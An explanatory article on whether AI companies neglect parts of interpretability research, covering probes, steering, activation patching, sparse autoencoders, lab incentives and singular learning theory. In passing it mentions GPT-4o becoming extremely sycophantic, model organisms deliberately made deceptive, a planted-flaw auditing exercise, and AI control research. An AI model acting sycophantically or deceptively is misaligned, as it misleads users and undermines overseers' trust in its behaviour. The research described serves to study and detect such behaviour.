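# Interpretability research that AI companies may neglect

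## Interpretability research and the claim that labs neglect parts of it

Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal workings. A neural network turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. Engineers don't set these numbers by hand. Instead, a training procedure repeatedly adjusts them by small amounts so that the network makes fewer errors on a large body of examples. The people who build a network therefore know the training procedure in full detail but may know very little about what the network has learned.

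Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that tries to identify the internal parts and steps by which a network computes its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to mid-2026, uses the term only for work in which researchers examine internal parts of the network and intervene on them, so that their conclusions concern cause and effect and not just correlation.

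Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the main frontier labs (companies that train the most capable AI models), all employ interpretability researchers. The neglect claim, held by some researchers and funders, is that company incentives still leave some useful interpretability directions with less work and money than they merit. Its proponents cite the study of how networks change during training, tests of interpretability methods, and attacks on popular techniques as examples.

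Most interpretability research starts from a finished network, whereas developmental interpretability studies how a network's internal structure forms during training. Hoogland (2023), in *Developmental Interpretability*, described its aim as building tools to detect, locate, interpret and prevent the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities. Hoogland and three colleagues proposed the programme in the post *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. In a review of that post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy called the programme one of the few agendas that try to understand deep learning "head on".

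The case for more testing is easier to make, because people in the field often make it themselves. Barez and colleagues call evaluation methods and safety benchmarks the field's most pressing open problems, and criticize papers that show hand-picked examples and don't compare their methods with simpler alternatives. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, included interpretability benchmarks among 21 research areas for which it had $40 million available. Martian, a start-up, has offered a $1 million prize for progress in interpretability, and its top priority is strong benchmarks.

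Researchers have usefully criticized popular interpretability techniques before. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output, were once a standard way to explain image classifiers. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2018 Adebayo and colleagues found some of these maps were insensitive to the network's parameters, which makes them poorly suited to explaining what the network learned.

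None of this shows that companies neglect the research, since a funder's list only states what the funder wants to fund. Delaney and Guest (2024) addressed the question more directly in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and found few or no papers in three categories where they also expected company incentives to stay weak. But their categories cover all of AI safety research, so they are too coarse to show whether companies neglect a particular part of interpretability.

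### The basic tools, on a French detector

Suppose a small language model reads a sentence and outputs "yes" or "no" to indicate whether it is in French, and is almost always right. The model might recognise French vocabulary, or it might respond to accent marks, which would work if its inputs included few Spanish sentences. Two networks can give identical answers on a test set but compute them quite differently, so a researcher has to examine the model's internal computations to find out which method it uses.

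**Activations.** The model splits the sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of, say, 1,000 numbers. Each list then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds to the list. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, and blocks called MLPs transform the list at each position separately. Activations are the numbers at an internal layer while the model processes an input. Here, $h$ stands for the activations at one layer and one token.

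**Features.** The simplest possibility is that a single neuron, one entry in such a list, represents French. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) describes a search for neurons of this kind. The researchers labelled texts in the target language 1 and all other texts 0, averaged each neuron's output over the tokens of a text, and looked for neurons that were active on the target language but not on the rest. Some such neurons exist. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists one described as responding to French connectors or conjunctions. But many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share neurons, but this remains a hypothesis.

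Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that stand for a recognisable concept. If $\phi$ is the direction for "French", the product $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing a feature changes the associated behaviour. A straight direction is only an approximation, since networks represent some concepts along curves.

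**Linear probes.** A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect whether a concept is present. For the French detector it computes

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the researcher fits $w$ and $b$ on sentences already labelled by language. If the probe classifies new sentences correctly, information about French is available in $h$. The model may still make no use of it. To check, a researcher can delete the probe's direction from the activations,

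$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

and let the model carry on from there. If its answers get worse, the deleted information mattered. If they stay the same, the result is ambiguous, because the network may hold a second copy somewhere else.

**Steering** changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. A common method subtracts the average activations on English sentences from the average on French ones, then adds the difference $v$ to the activations $h$ during a run, giving $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $\alpha$ is large enough, the detector should output "yes" to an English sentence. In a general-purpose model, the same method can push the replies into French. Much of the appeal is that steering requires no retraining, though a direction that works on one kind of text often works less well on another.

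**Activation patching.** Here the researcher replaces activations from one run with activations from another, to see which parts cause an output. Run the detector on "Le chat dort" and again on "The cat sleeps", saving the activations both times. Then repeat the French run, but overwrite one component $S$ with its saved values $\tilde h_S$ from the English run. The effect of that component is

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big),$$

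where $f$ is the model, $x$ is the French sentence and $M$ is some measure of the output, such as the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". Say $M$ is 4 in the untouched run. If patching one attention head brings it down to 0.5, the effect is 3.5 and that head matters a good deal. If patching another leaves it at 3.9, that one hardly does, at least for this pair of sentences.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. The detector's circuit might consist of early MLPs that mark tokens such as "le" as French-looking, an attention head that carries the marks to the end of the sentence, and a late MLP that adds them up. A circuit is necessary if knocking it out damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when the researcher patches everything outside the circuit with values from the other run. Few circuits are small and also pass both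 tests cleanly. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour.

**Sparse autoencoders.** A probe needs labels, so it can only find what the researcher already thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs none. It is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It has two halves. The encoder takes the activations and produces a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

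$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, which switches most features off. The decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from the features that remain:

$$\hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The dictionary has several times more features than there are activations, so 1,000 activations might get 8,000 features. For the input "Le chat dort", the output might be 2.1 times a direction that tracks French, plus 1.4 times one that tracks animals, plus very little else.

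Training minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over a great many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but a tiny change in $z$ almost never changes that number, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Summing the feature strengths works instead, but it has side effects. The autoencoder could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every $z_i$ and doubling every column of the decoder, so researchers usually fix the columns at length one. The penalty also reduces the strength of features that are clearly present. One popular variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each input.

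The features come without names, so a person, or more often another language model, reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a description. Researchers can also find the language features by comparing activity across languages. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) ran 1,000 English sentences and their translations through a model and picked, for each language, the three features whose activity differed most. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) describes how the decoder then turns such features into a steering signal for the model.

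A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct a model's activations with low loss in a way that has nothing to do with how the model computes, and a feature that is easy to describe may have no effect on the output. Researchers still disagree about how often this happens and whether SAEs work better than tools that need much less compute.

Settling such disputes takes a few standard checks. A baseline is a simple method that a new method must beat. The linear probe is an obvious baseline for finding French in the activations. A null test checks that a method finds nothing when there is nothing to find, for example in an untrained network with random parameters. This test can be hard to pass because even random activations differ from word to word. A probe may well pick out French in the untrained network, and then its success on the trained network is poor evidence of what training added. Ground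 truth is a known correct answer against which a researcher can check an explanation. Ordinary networks lack one, so researchers build small artificial networks whose mechanism they know in advance.

### Who does interpretability in 2026

By September 2026 every frontier lab had a team working out what its own AI was doing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Anthropic's interpretability team says it aims to understand how language models work internally, as a foundation for safety. Google DeepMind has released a large open set of interpretability tools, which it compares to a microscope.

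Much interpretability research happens outside the frontier labs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* has 27 authors, one of whom lists a frontier lab as an affiliation (Anthropic, alongside MIT). The rest come mostly from universities, with some from start-ups such as Martian and nonprofits such as EleutherAI. *AI Action Plan RFI*, a March 2025 submission to the US government, also describes Goodfire, a company that applies mechanistic interpretability for clients including biomedical organisations, and Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems and audits those systems under contract to labs and governments. Funding also comes from outside the labs. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project for methods that detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models.

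Researchers sometimes move between AI labs and outside organisations, and the two sometimes work together. Goodfire's Tom McGrath used to be a researcher at Google DeepMind, and in August 2025 Goodfire and Anthropic organised a meeting of academic and industry researchers on the field's next five years. So classifying a paper as "company" or "independent" by the affiliation on its first page will sometimes mislead.

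### What "neglected" can mean

People use the word for three different situations, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

A research direction may have few people working on it anywhere. *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, an entry in a yearly review of AI safety research, estimates that between 10 and 50 full-time researchers work on that subject. That is a small number, but it doesn't show how many researchers the subject should have.

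Companies may instead do little work on a research direction that many people pursue elsewhere, which can be a sensible division of labour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, recommends choosing problems by comparative advantage. A lab employee's obvious advantage is access to the lab's own largest models, which a mathematician studying the training of a two-layer network does not need.

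A direction may also be under-supplied, meaning that people do less of it than its value warrants. This can be true of a direction with five hundred people, while one with five can be overstaffed if the idea is bad. Under-supply is the only sense of neglect that is a criticism. It is also much the hardest to establish, because it requires comparing what one more researcher would achieve here with what the same person would achieve on something else. Barez and colleagues ask for this estimate before anyone makes large investments in mechanistic interpretability.

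People disagree about the value of interpretability as a whole, as well as the value of its parts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* urges the US government to invest more in the field as a whole. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025), a Stanford researcher who loves the subject, could not point to a success story in safety. He notes that when OpenAI's GPT-4o model became extremely sycophantic, people caught the problem by observing its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find a circuit. Someone who gives that example a lot of weight could accept that a research direction is tiny and absent from every lab, and still think it has about the right number of people.

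To judge whether labs neglect a particular direction, it is useful to know who did the work, who paid for it, and whether companies used the result. If lab employees did the work, the labs have not ignored the direction, whatever the totals look like. If a philanthropic funder paid outsiders, a company may be absent only because someone else got there first. Use is the most informative of these facts. A company that builds on outside research evidently finds it valuable, and if the company contributed nothing to the cost, the research may be under-supplied. A lack of visible use is harder to interpret, because the result may be no good, it may benefit the public but not the company, or the company may be using it without telling anyone.

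## How company incentives could steer interpretability research

The usual explanation for why companies would neglect research worth doing is that they favour research that brings them some return. On this account, some directions bring companies less return than others that would help safety just as much, so they get little money and few people inside companies, and outsiders don't make up the difference.

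### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Delaney and Guest consider three incentives for a company to do safety research. A good reputation for safety attracts staff and customers. Some research helps a company comply with regulation. And some makes the product more useful. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a safety technique and made chatbots much more helpful. Delaney and Guest left out the values of employees and leaders because they couldn't tell how a concern for safety would affect which topics a company researched, and because they thought companies might become more profit-driven as the financial stakes rose.

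They expect mechanistic interpretability to do little for a company's reputation with customers but to impress technical people, which helps with hiring. Alternatively, they suggest, the amount of research may reflect Anthropic's values and history more than any general incentive, because Anthropic produced most of the interpretability papers in their sample. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gives a history in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that fits this explanation. Chris Olah worked on mechanistic interpretability at Google and then at OpenAI, and when he, Amodei and others founded Anthropic, they made it a central part of the company's direction.

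Regulation could encourage or discourage interpretability research. Several jurisdictions are considering rules that would require explanations for certain AI decisions, and a company that understands its models would find such rules easier to meet. But better tools might also make new rules more likely. Delaney and Guest give the example of a law that forbids driverless cars to consider pedestrians' demographic details when modelling a crash. A company could hardly show that it complied without interpretability, so it might worry that progress would lead to such a law. Amodei notes that lenders can't use opaque models for mortgage assessments where the law requires an explanation, and in April 2025 he announced that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage in such industries. But he also opposed any mandate to inspect models' internals, at least for now, because the methods were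 too immature for anyone to know what a law should require. Voluntary commitments now put less pressure on companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a Future of Life Institute report that found the largest companies were weakening key safety commitments before governments had put a durable substitute in place.

Delaney and Guest think understanding models better should make them easier to improve. The benefit is indirect, because nobody knows in advance which improvements will follow, but it could be large.

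Two of Delaney and Guest's 2024 predictions give some idea of how far to trust this kind of analysis. One was about AI control, techniques that keep a model from doing harm even if it is inclined to. They found no company papers on control and predicted that companies would take it up if outsiders showed it was promising. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026), the departing chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), recalls that no developer had such safeguards when the institute began its control research. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed some.

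The other prediction was about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as deceptiveness, to study it. Delaney and Guest expected this work to stay unattractive to companies, since the publicity could alarm people and a company that knew about a danger might be liable for it. But by April 2025 Amodei was describing many such experiments at Anthropic, including one where a team planted a flaw in a model for other teams to find. Delaney and Guest had allowed that Anthropic might be an exception. The incentives they describe may well be a fair guide to companies in general, but Anthropic is one of only three labs considered here.

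### Predictions for theory, benchmarks and critiques

Delaney and Guest treat mechanistic interpretability as a single category, so the predictions below are inferences from their framework. Each is based on comparing a research direction with the most similar category they analysed.

Developmental interpretability draws on a theory of how networks learn. That theory most resembles what they call safety by design, the search for new kinds of AI that are safe from the outset. They judged companies' incentives to pursue safety by design to be weak because the work is speculative, slow and unlikely to improve products soon. A theory of training also has little to offer customers, and it doesn't explain why a model made a particular decision, as explainability rules would require.

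Its usefulness is harder to judge. Companies spend enormous sums on training, so they would highly value a theory that reliably predicted how a change in the data would affect the finished model. The founders of Resolution, a nonprofit that includes many of the leading researchers in this area, argue in *Resolution (fka Sequent)* (2026) that a better understanding of deep learning could soon improve post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. If so, companies will probably leave the early theory to others and move quickly once it yields a tool that works on large models. They might not announce their work on it, because publishing research that makes models more capable helps competitors.

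Benchmarks for interpretability methods are most like safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous properties. Companies want evaluations that make their models look safe and satisfy regulators, and Delaney and Guest warn that this gives them a reason to design tests that are easy to pass. The stakes are lower for an interpretability benchmark because it tests a method, not a product. Still, a company that has invested in a method would rather choose the test itself. It also needs to know which methods work so that it doesn't waste staff and compute on bad ones, but a private test is enough for that, and a public benchmark would also help its rivals. Companies will therefore probably do plenty of internal testing, while public benchmarks will mostly come from outside or suit the company's own tools. A benchmark that settled which explanations are good enough would also weaken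 Amodei's objection to mandating them, so a company that dislikes mandates has a mild reason not to build one.

Critiques, like model organisms, produce evidence that a company may not want to have. A company that shows its own method is unreliable embarrasses itself, and if it has cited the method as evidence that a model is safe, it undermines that evidence too. It still benefits from knowing, so it has an incentive to run the experiment and keep the result private. It avoids these problems when it critiques a rival's method. Regulation might even give companies a reason to publish, since proof that explanations are unreliable is a good argument against a law that requires them.

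### Slow payoffs, urgent work and unwelcome results

Delaney and Guest expect companies to prefer techniques they can use soon over ones that need years more research. This pressure seems to have grown at Google DeepMind. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), current and former staff said the lab had organised itself more tightly around its commercial Gemini models, and some researchers felt that this displaced open-ended science. The article's evidence is not specifically about interpretability. But the lab has moved even the scientists behind AlphaFold, its Nobel-winning protein model, onto other projects, so it is unlikely to be patient with a speculative theory of training.

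Urgent safety work can also crowd out slow research, even when no one is thinking about profit. When Irving left DeepMind for AISI, he believed that most of the safety research he wanted to do fitted better inside a company, a view he now calls "a bad take". Some research is easiest to do in a company, such as work that needs reinforcement learning at full scale or complete access to the internals of the most capable models. But Irving writes that people who do that work can easily come to think it is the part that matters, and that this, along with shared culture and some groupthink, leaves company safety efforts within a fairly narrow range of strategies. He has a stake in the argument because he is a founder of Resolution, which pursues other strategies. He and his co-founders also worry about the pull of urgent work inside their own nonprofit, which suggests that the problem isn't limited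 to companies.

Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* why his team at Google DeepMind now prefers nearer-term projects that it can test on today's models. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that choosing research by its expected payoff steers people away from important science, because Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their discoveries would change the world. That is a fair point about breakthroughs, but it doesn't help a research manager decide which of many unproven ideas to back.

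There is some evidence that companies resist publishing unwelcome results. Nolan recounts an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. The changes reportedly made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* relays a WIRED report that OpenAI had grown guarded about publishing negative economic findings, such as data on jobs that AI might replace, and that at least two employees had quit over it. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the economic team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025).

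However, companies may not be as cautious about interpretability methods such as sparse autoencoders as they are about products and jobs, which are more sensitive subjects. Google DeepMind has published failures of its own interpretability methods. A researcher who has spent years on a method also has personal reasons not to discredit it, but these are just as strong at a university.

### Who has access to the models

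Whether outsiders can fill the gaps depends partly on how much access they have to models. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, submitted to the US government in March 2025, Bau, McGrath and colleagues complained that research on reasoning models had settled on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, even though they considered OpenAI's reasoning models superior. DeepSeek had released its model's parameters, whereas OpenAI gave outsiders no view of its models' internal computations. They proposed wider use of the National Deep Inference Fabric, which Bau directs. It runs researchers' code on secure machines alongside the model, so researchers can study and alter the model's activations while the owner keeps the parameters private.

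Amodei writes that many parts of interpretability research don't require huge computing resources, and Delaney and Guest think academia may be especially well suited to it for that reason. An academic can build a benchmark or test a popular technique on a small open model. A company could object that the result might not hold on a large model, and only the company can check. Developmental interpretability is harder still for outsiders because it needs copies of a model saved throughout training, and companies that release a model usually release only the finished version. If companies ignore this research, outsiders can develop the theory but can't easily test it at the scale where it would matter most.

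### The rocket analogy and its critics

Incentives are one possible explanation for what companies study. Others came up in a debate on the forum LessWrong, which began in October 2024 with *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a short post by a user called plex. Plex had been surprised that the space race took 4.4 per cent of the US federal budget at its peak, until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. By analogy, plex argued, interpretability has come to dominate AI safety research because companies that can see inside their networks can find ways to make them more capable. If plex is right, interpretability work with no commercial use should lag behind the rest, which is roughly the claim that companies neglect such work.

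The history in *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* is less well supported than the post suggests. One commenter noted that launch vehicles made up less than half of the Apollo budget, and that NASA tended to modify existing military rockets rather than the military modifying NASA's.

Another commenter disputed the part about AI, arguing that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major advance in capabilities that wouldn't have happened anyway. In reply, plex cited Hyena, a proposed substitute for the attention mechanism in transformers. Potts later gave more examples of interpretability improving models. In one, researchers who had studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns, later designed better state space models, a rival to the transformer. His most consequential example is an improvement in how transformers track word order, which helped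 make very long inputs possible. But that example counts only if interpretability includes any careful study of how networks behave, and companies would do much of that work without calling it interpretability.

A simpler explanation, from the commenter who doubted the capabilities story, is that until a research direction produces concrete results, a lab's decision to invest in it depends largely on chance, namely what appeals to its research leaders and whether a good researcher who wants to work on it is available. The commenter says interpretability attracts people because it offers well-defined projects with quick feedback, while many other approaches to alignment are "utterly soul grinding". On this account, a lab might not work on singular learning theory simply because nobody there knows the mathematics, and a single hire could change that.

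The same commenter granted that organisations driven by incentives tend to neglect work whose benefits are large but diffuse. A public benchmark fits that description. Another participant answered that following incentives needn't make a company short-sighted, since the leaders of successful companies often back projects whose benefits come only years later. The first commenter thought few leaders manage this across a whole company.

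Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that commercial incentives work through researchers' careers. He said mechanistic interpretability teaches ordinary machine learning engineering skills, so young researchers who take it up can still fall back on well-paid jobs. He added that Anthropic and Google DeepMind like to sponsor junior researchers in this area because the companies know how to judge the work and think such hires are more likely to move on to improving capabilities. One respondent doubted that Google DeepMind hired interpretability researchers with this in mind, but found the motive plausible for junior posts at Anthropic. Another asked whether Habryka had cause and effect reversed, since people who already have engineering experience may be drawn to interpretability.

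If Habryka's explanation is right, theory should have a much greater shortage of researchers than benchmarks or critiques, both inside and outside companies. Building a benchmark and testing someone else's method are good practice for an engineering job, while singular learning theory rests on algebraic geometry, which few such jobs reward. In a later review of the post, plex acknowledged that commenters had raised other explanations, including Habryka's, but mostly stood by the main claim. The participants argued mainly from their impressions of the labs, which differ.

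### Evidence that would count for and against

The cases in the following sections can support the neglect claim or weaken it in fairly specific ways.

| Direction | Would support the claim | Would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developmental interpretability | Outsiders do and fund nearly all the work, and their tools give reliable results on large models | Labs do or fund a good share of it, or the tools do no better than cheap baselines |
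| Benchmarks | Outsiders build the shared benchmarks, while labs test their methods only on tasks they chose themselves | Lab researchers help build shared benchmarks, or report results on them even when their own methods do badly |
| Critiques | Damaging results come from outside, and the lab behind the method carries on as before | Lab researchers publish damaging results about their own methods and change course |

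Comparing the labs would help separate the effects of incentives from those of taste and chance. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI face similar commercial pressures, so if those pressures determine what gets studied, all three should have much the same gaps in their research. If leaders' taste and available staff determine it, the gaps should differ between labs and change when particular people move, as Chris Olah did when he took his research programme from Google to OpenAI and then to Anthropic.

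Praise from inside a lab is weak evidence, because a lab can agree that somebody should fund a subject without committing to anything. For example, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described Resolution's portfolio as "under-resourced research bets" in his newsletter, *Import AI 461* (2026). It is better evidence when labs use the research, as they have with control research.

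## Singular learning theory and how it measures a trained network

Developmental interpretability takes its main measurement tool from singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of learning in models where many parameter settings give the same behaviour. The claim that companies may neglect this research depends partly on whether SLT applies to real networks. If it doesn't, companies have a good scientific reason not to pursue it, whatever their incentives.

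### Why counting parameters overstates complexity

A network's loss measures how badly it fits the data. In SLT the loss is the average of $-\log p$ over the training examples, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. The loss landscape treats the loss as a height above each possible parameter setting, and training moves the network downhill.

In classical statistics, the bottom of the loss landscape is usually a bowl, with one best parameter setting and a loss that rises in every direction away from it. Such models are called regular, which means that no two parameter settings give the same output probabilities and that the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly those probabilities respond to small parameter changes, is positive definite everywhere. All other models are singular. Most classical results assume a regular model, according to *A Basin-Selection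 Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), but layered neural networks are singular.

Parameter changes that don't affect the function a network computes are easy to find. For example, doubling the weights going into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights coming out leaves the function unchanged. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value.

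The smallest example is the two-layer network $f(x) = abx$, which has two parameters but only one adjustable slope, their product $ab$. If the data come from the line $y = 6x$, every pair with $ab = 6$ fits perfectly, and these pairs form curves along which the parameters can change without affecting the output. If the data come from the flat line $y = 0$, the best pairs have $a = 0$ or $b = 0$, and they form two lines that cross. The crossing point is a singularity, where the set of best pairs stops being a smooth curve. Watanabe used algebraic geometry to handle such points.

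### The learning coefficient

In place of the parameter count, SLT has the learning coefficient $\lambda$, which describes how quickly good settings run out as the standard rises. Take all the settings near a minimum whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the loss at the minimum, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be their volume. For small $\varepsilon$,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}(-\log \varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

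Here $c$ is a constant and $m$, the multiplicity, is a whole number. When $m$ is 1, the logarithm drops out and the volume shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$.

Suppose a model has one parameter and its excess loss is $w^2$. The loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum when $w$ lies between $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, an interval of width $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 cuts the width from 0.2 to 0.02.

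If the excess loss is $w^4$, the interval has width $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. The same reduction in $\varepsilon$, from 0.01 to 0.0001, cuts the width only from 0.63 to 0.2, because the loss is so flat near its minimum.

At an ordinary minimum in $d$ dimensions, the excess loss looks like $w_1^2 + \dots + w_d^2$. The settings with excess loss below $\varepsilon$ fill a ball of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, whose volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, so $\lambda = d/2$. Since $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters in a regular model, it is natural to treat $2\lambda$ as an effective number of parameters in a singular one. The network $abx$ has $\lambda = 1/2$, which gives one effective parameter. This matches the network, whose output depends on $a$ and $b$ only through the product $ab$.

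*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to the neighbourhood of a single trained network. It describes the result, the local learning coefficient (LLC), as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. A lower LLC means a simpler network, in the sense that its parameters can be specified less precisely while keeping the error small.

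The LLC resembles older measures of how flat a minimum is, but differs from them. An excess loss of $100w^2$ curves a hundred times more sharply than $w^2$, but both have $\lambda = 1/2$ because steepness changes only the constant $c$. Lau and colleagues also prove that $\lambda$ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, whereas rescaling the weights can change a measure based on curvature.

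$\lambda$ can differ greatly from the parameter count. Deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix after another with no other operation in between, have more parameters the deeper they are. Yet when Lau and colleagues calculated $\lambda$ for many random networks of this type, with up to 800 hidden layers, it tended to fall with depth.

### Watanabe's free energy formula

The learning coefficient matters because of what it implies for a Bayesian learner. Such a learner starts with a prior $\varphi(w)$, a distribution over parameter settings, and reweights each setting by how well it explains $n$ training examples. The total weight of a region $W$ of the landscape is

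$$Z_n(W) = \int_W e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw,$$

where $L_n$ is the loss on those examples. The free energy of the region is $F_n = -\log Z_n$. If one region's free energy is lower than another's by 1, the learner gives it about 2.7 times as much probability. Watanabe proved that, as $n$ grows,

$$F_n(W) \approx nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n,$$

where $w^*$ is the best setting in the region and the logarithm is natural. The exact formula also has a term in $\log\log n$ and a remainder that stays bounded.

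A rough argument shows where $\lambda \log n$ comes from. The factor $e^{-nL_n}$ gives almost no weight to settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$. The settings within about $1/n$ of the minimum have a volume of roughly $(1/n)^{\lambda}$, and the negative logarithm of this volume is $\lambda \log n$. For a regular model this is $\frac{d}{2}\log n$, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between statistical models.

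The formula trades accuracy against complexity. The accuracy term grows in proportion to $n$, but the complexity term grows only in proportion to $\log n$, so accuracy matters more as data accumulate. With less data, a simpler but less accurate solution can have the lower free energy, as Liam Carroll explains in *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*.

For example, suppose solution A has a loss 0.01 lower than solution B but a learning coefficient 5 higher. A has the lower free energy when

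$$0.01\,n > 5 \log n,$$

which holds once $n$ exceeds about 4,170. At 1,000 examples, A's accuracy is worth 10 units of free energy and its complexity costs 34.5, so the learner prefers B by tens of billions to one. At 10,000 examples the accuracy is worth 100 and the complexity costs only 46, and the preference for A is even more lopsided. Bayesian learning would therefore switch fairly abruptly from B to A as the data grew. SLT researchers call this a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. The exact switching point is less certain than the arithmetic suggests, since a difference of 5 in the bounded terms would shift it by more than 500 examples.

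### Estimating the coefficient by noisy sampling

Mathematicians can calculate $\lambda$ exactly for only a few kinds of network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists deep linear networks among the solved cases, while mathematicians have only upper bounds for many three-layer networks. Researchers have to estimate $\lambda$ for anything like a language model.

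Lau and colleagues, who worked at two Australian universities and the research group Timaeus, built the estimator that most of the field uses. It adds noise to the trained parameters $w^*$, lets them wander nearby, and records how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}.$$

The average is over settings drawn with probability proportional to

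$$\exp\!\Big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w - w^*\|^2\Big).$$

The term with $\gamma$ keeps the samples close to $w^*$. If the loss hardly rises in many directions around the trained network, the estimate is low.

Ignoring the $\gamma$ term, the estimator gives the right answer in the simple cases above. For an excess loss of $w^2$, the samples follow a bell curve with an average excess loss of $1/(2n\beta)$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives $1/2$. For $w^4$, the average is $1/(4n\beta)$, which gives $1/4$. In a realistic case with 100,000 examples, $n\beta$ is about 8,700, so an average rise of 0.01 in the loss gives an LLC of about 87.

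To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step changes the parameters by

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(-n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w) + \gamma(w^* - w)\Big) + \sqrt{\eta}\,\xi,$$

where $L_B$ is the loss on a small random batch of examples, $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi$ is random noise. This is close to an ordinary training step, plus a pull back towards $w^*$ and a random kick. It costs about as much as a training step too, and a run takes thousands of them.

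Researchers can test the estimator on deep linear networks, where theory gives the true LLC. Lau and colleagues generated several hundred of these networks, with between about a thousand and 100 million parameters, and their estimates closely followed the theoretical values. But those values were for the most degenerate points in each network's landscape, so they were only lower bounds on the LLC at the randomly chosen points where the team measured it. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, fixed this by generating points whose LLC they could calculate exactly, and then compared five samplers.

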